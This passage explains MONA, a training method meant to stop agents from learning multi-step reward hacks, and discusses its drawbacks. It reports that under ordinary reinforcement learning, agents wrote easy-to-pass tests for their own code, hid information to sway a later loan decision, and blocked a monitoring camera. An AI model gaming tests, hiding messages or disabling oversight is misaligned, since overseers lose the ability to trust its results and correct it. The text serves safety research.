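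The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and earned reward when the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA avoided this and produced better programs. In another, a model learned under ordinary training to pass on hidden information that would influence a later decision about a loan. In the third, a simple grid world, an agent under ordinary training learned to block the camera monitoring it. MONA prevented both behaviors.

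The drawback is that MONA also discards good plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't appreciate. An overseer who shared the experts' doubts about ever-larger number fields might have rejected the step that led to the unit distance proof. An agent trained this way can still carry out each step better than its overseer could, and it can propose steps that the overseer wouldn't have thought of but recognizes as good. But it can't learn from later success that a step was better than the overseer believed. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step, which can include thousands of tokens of reasoning before the model acts.
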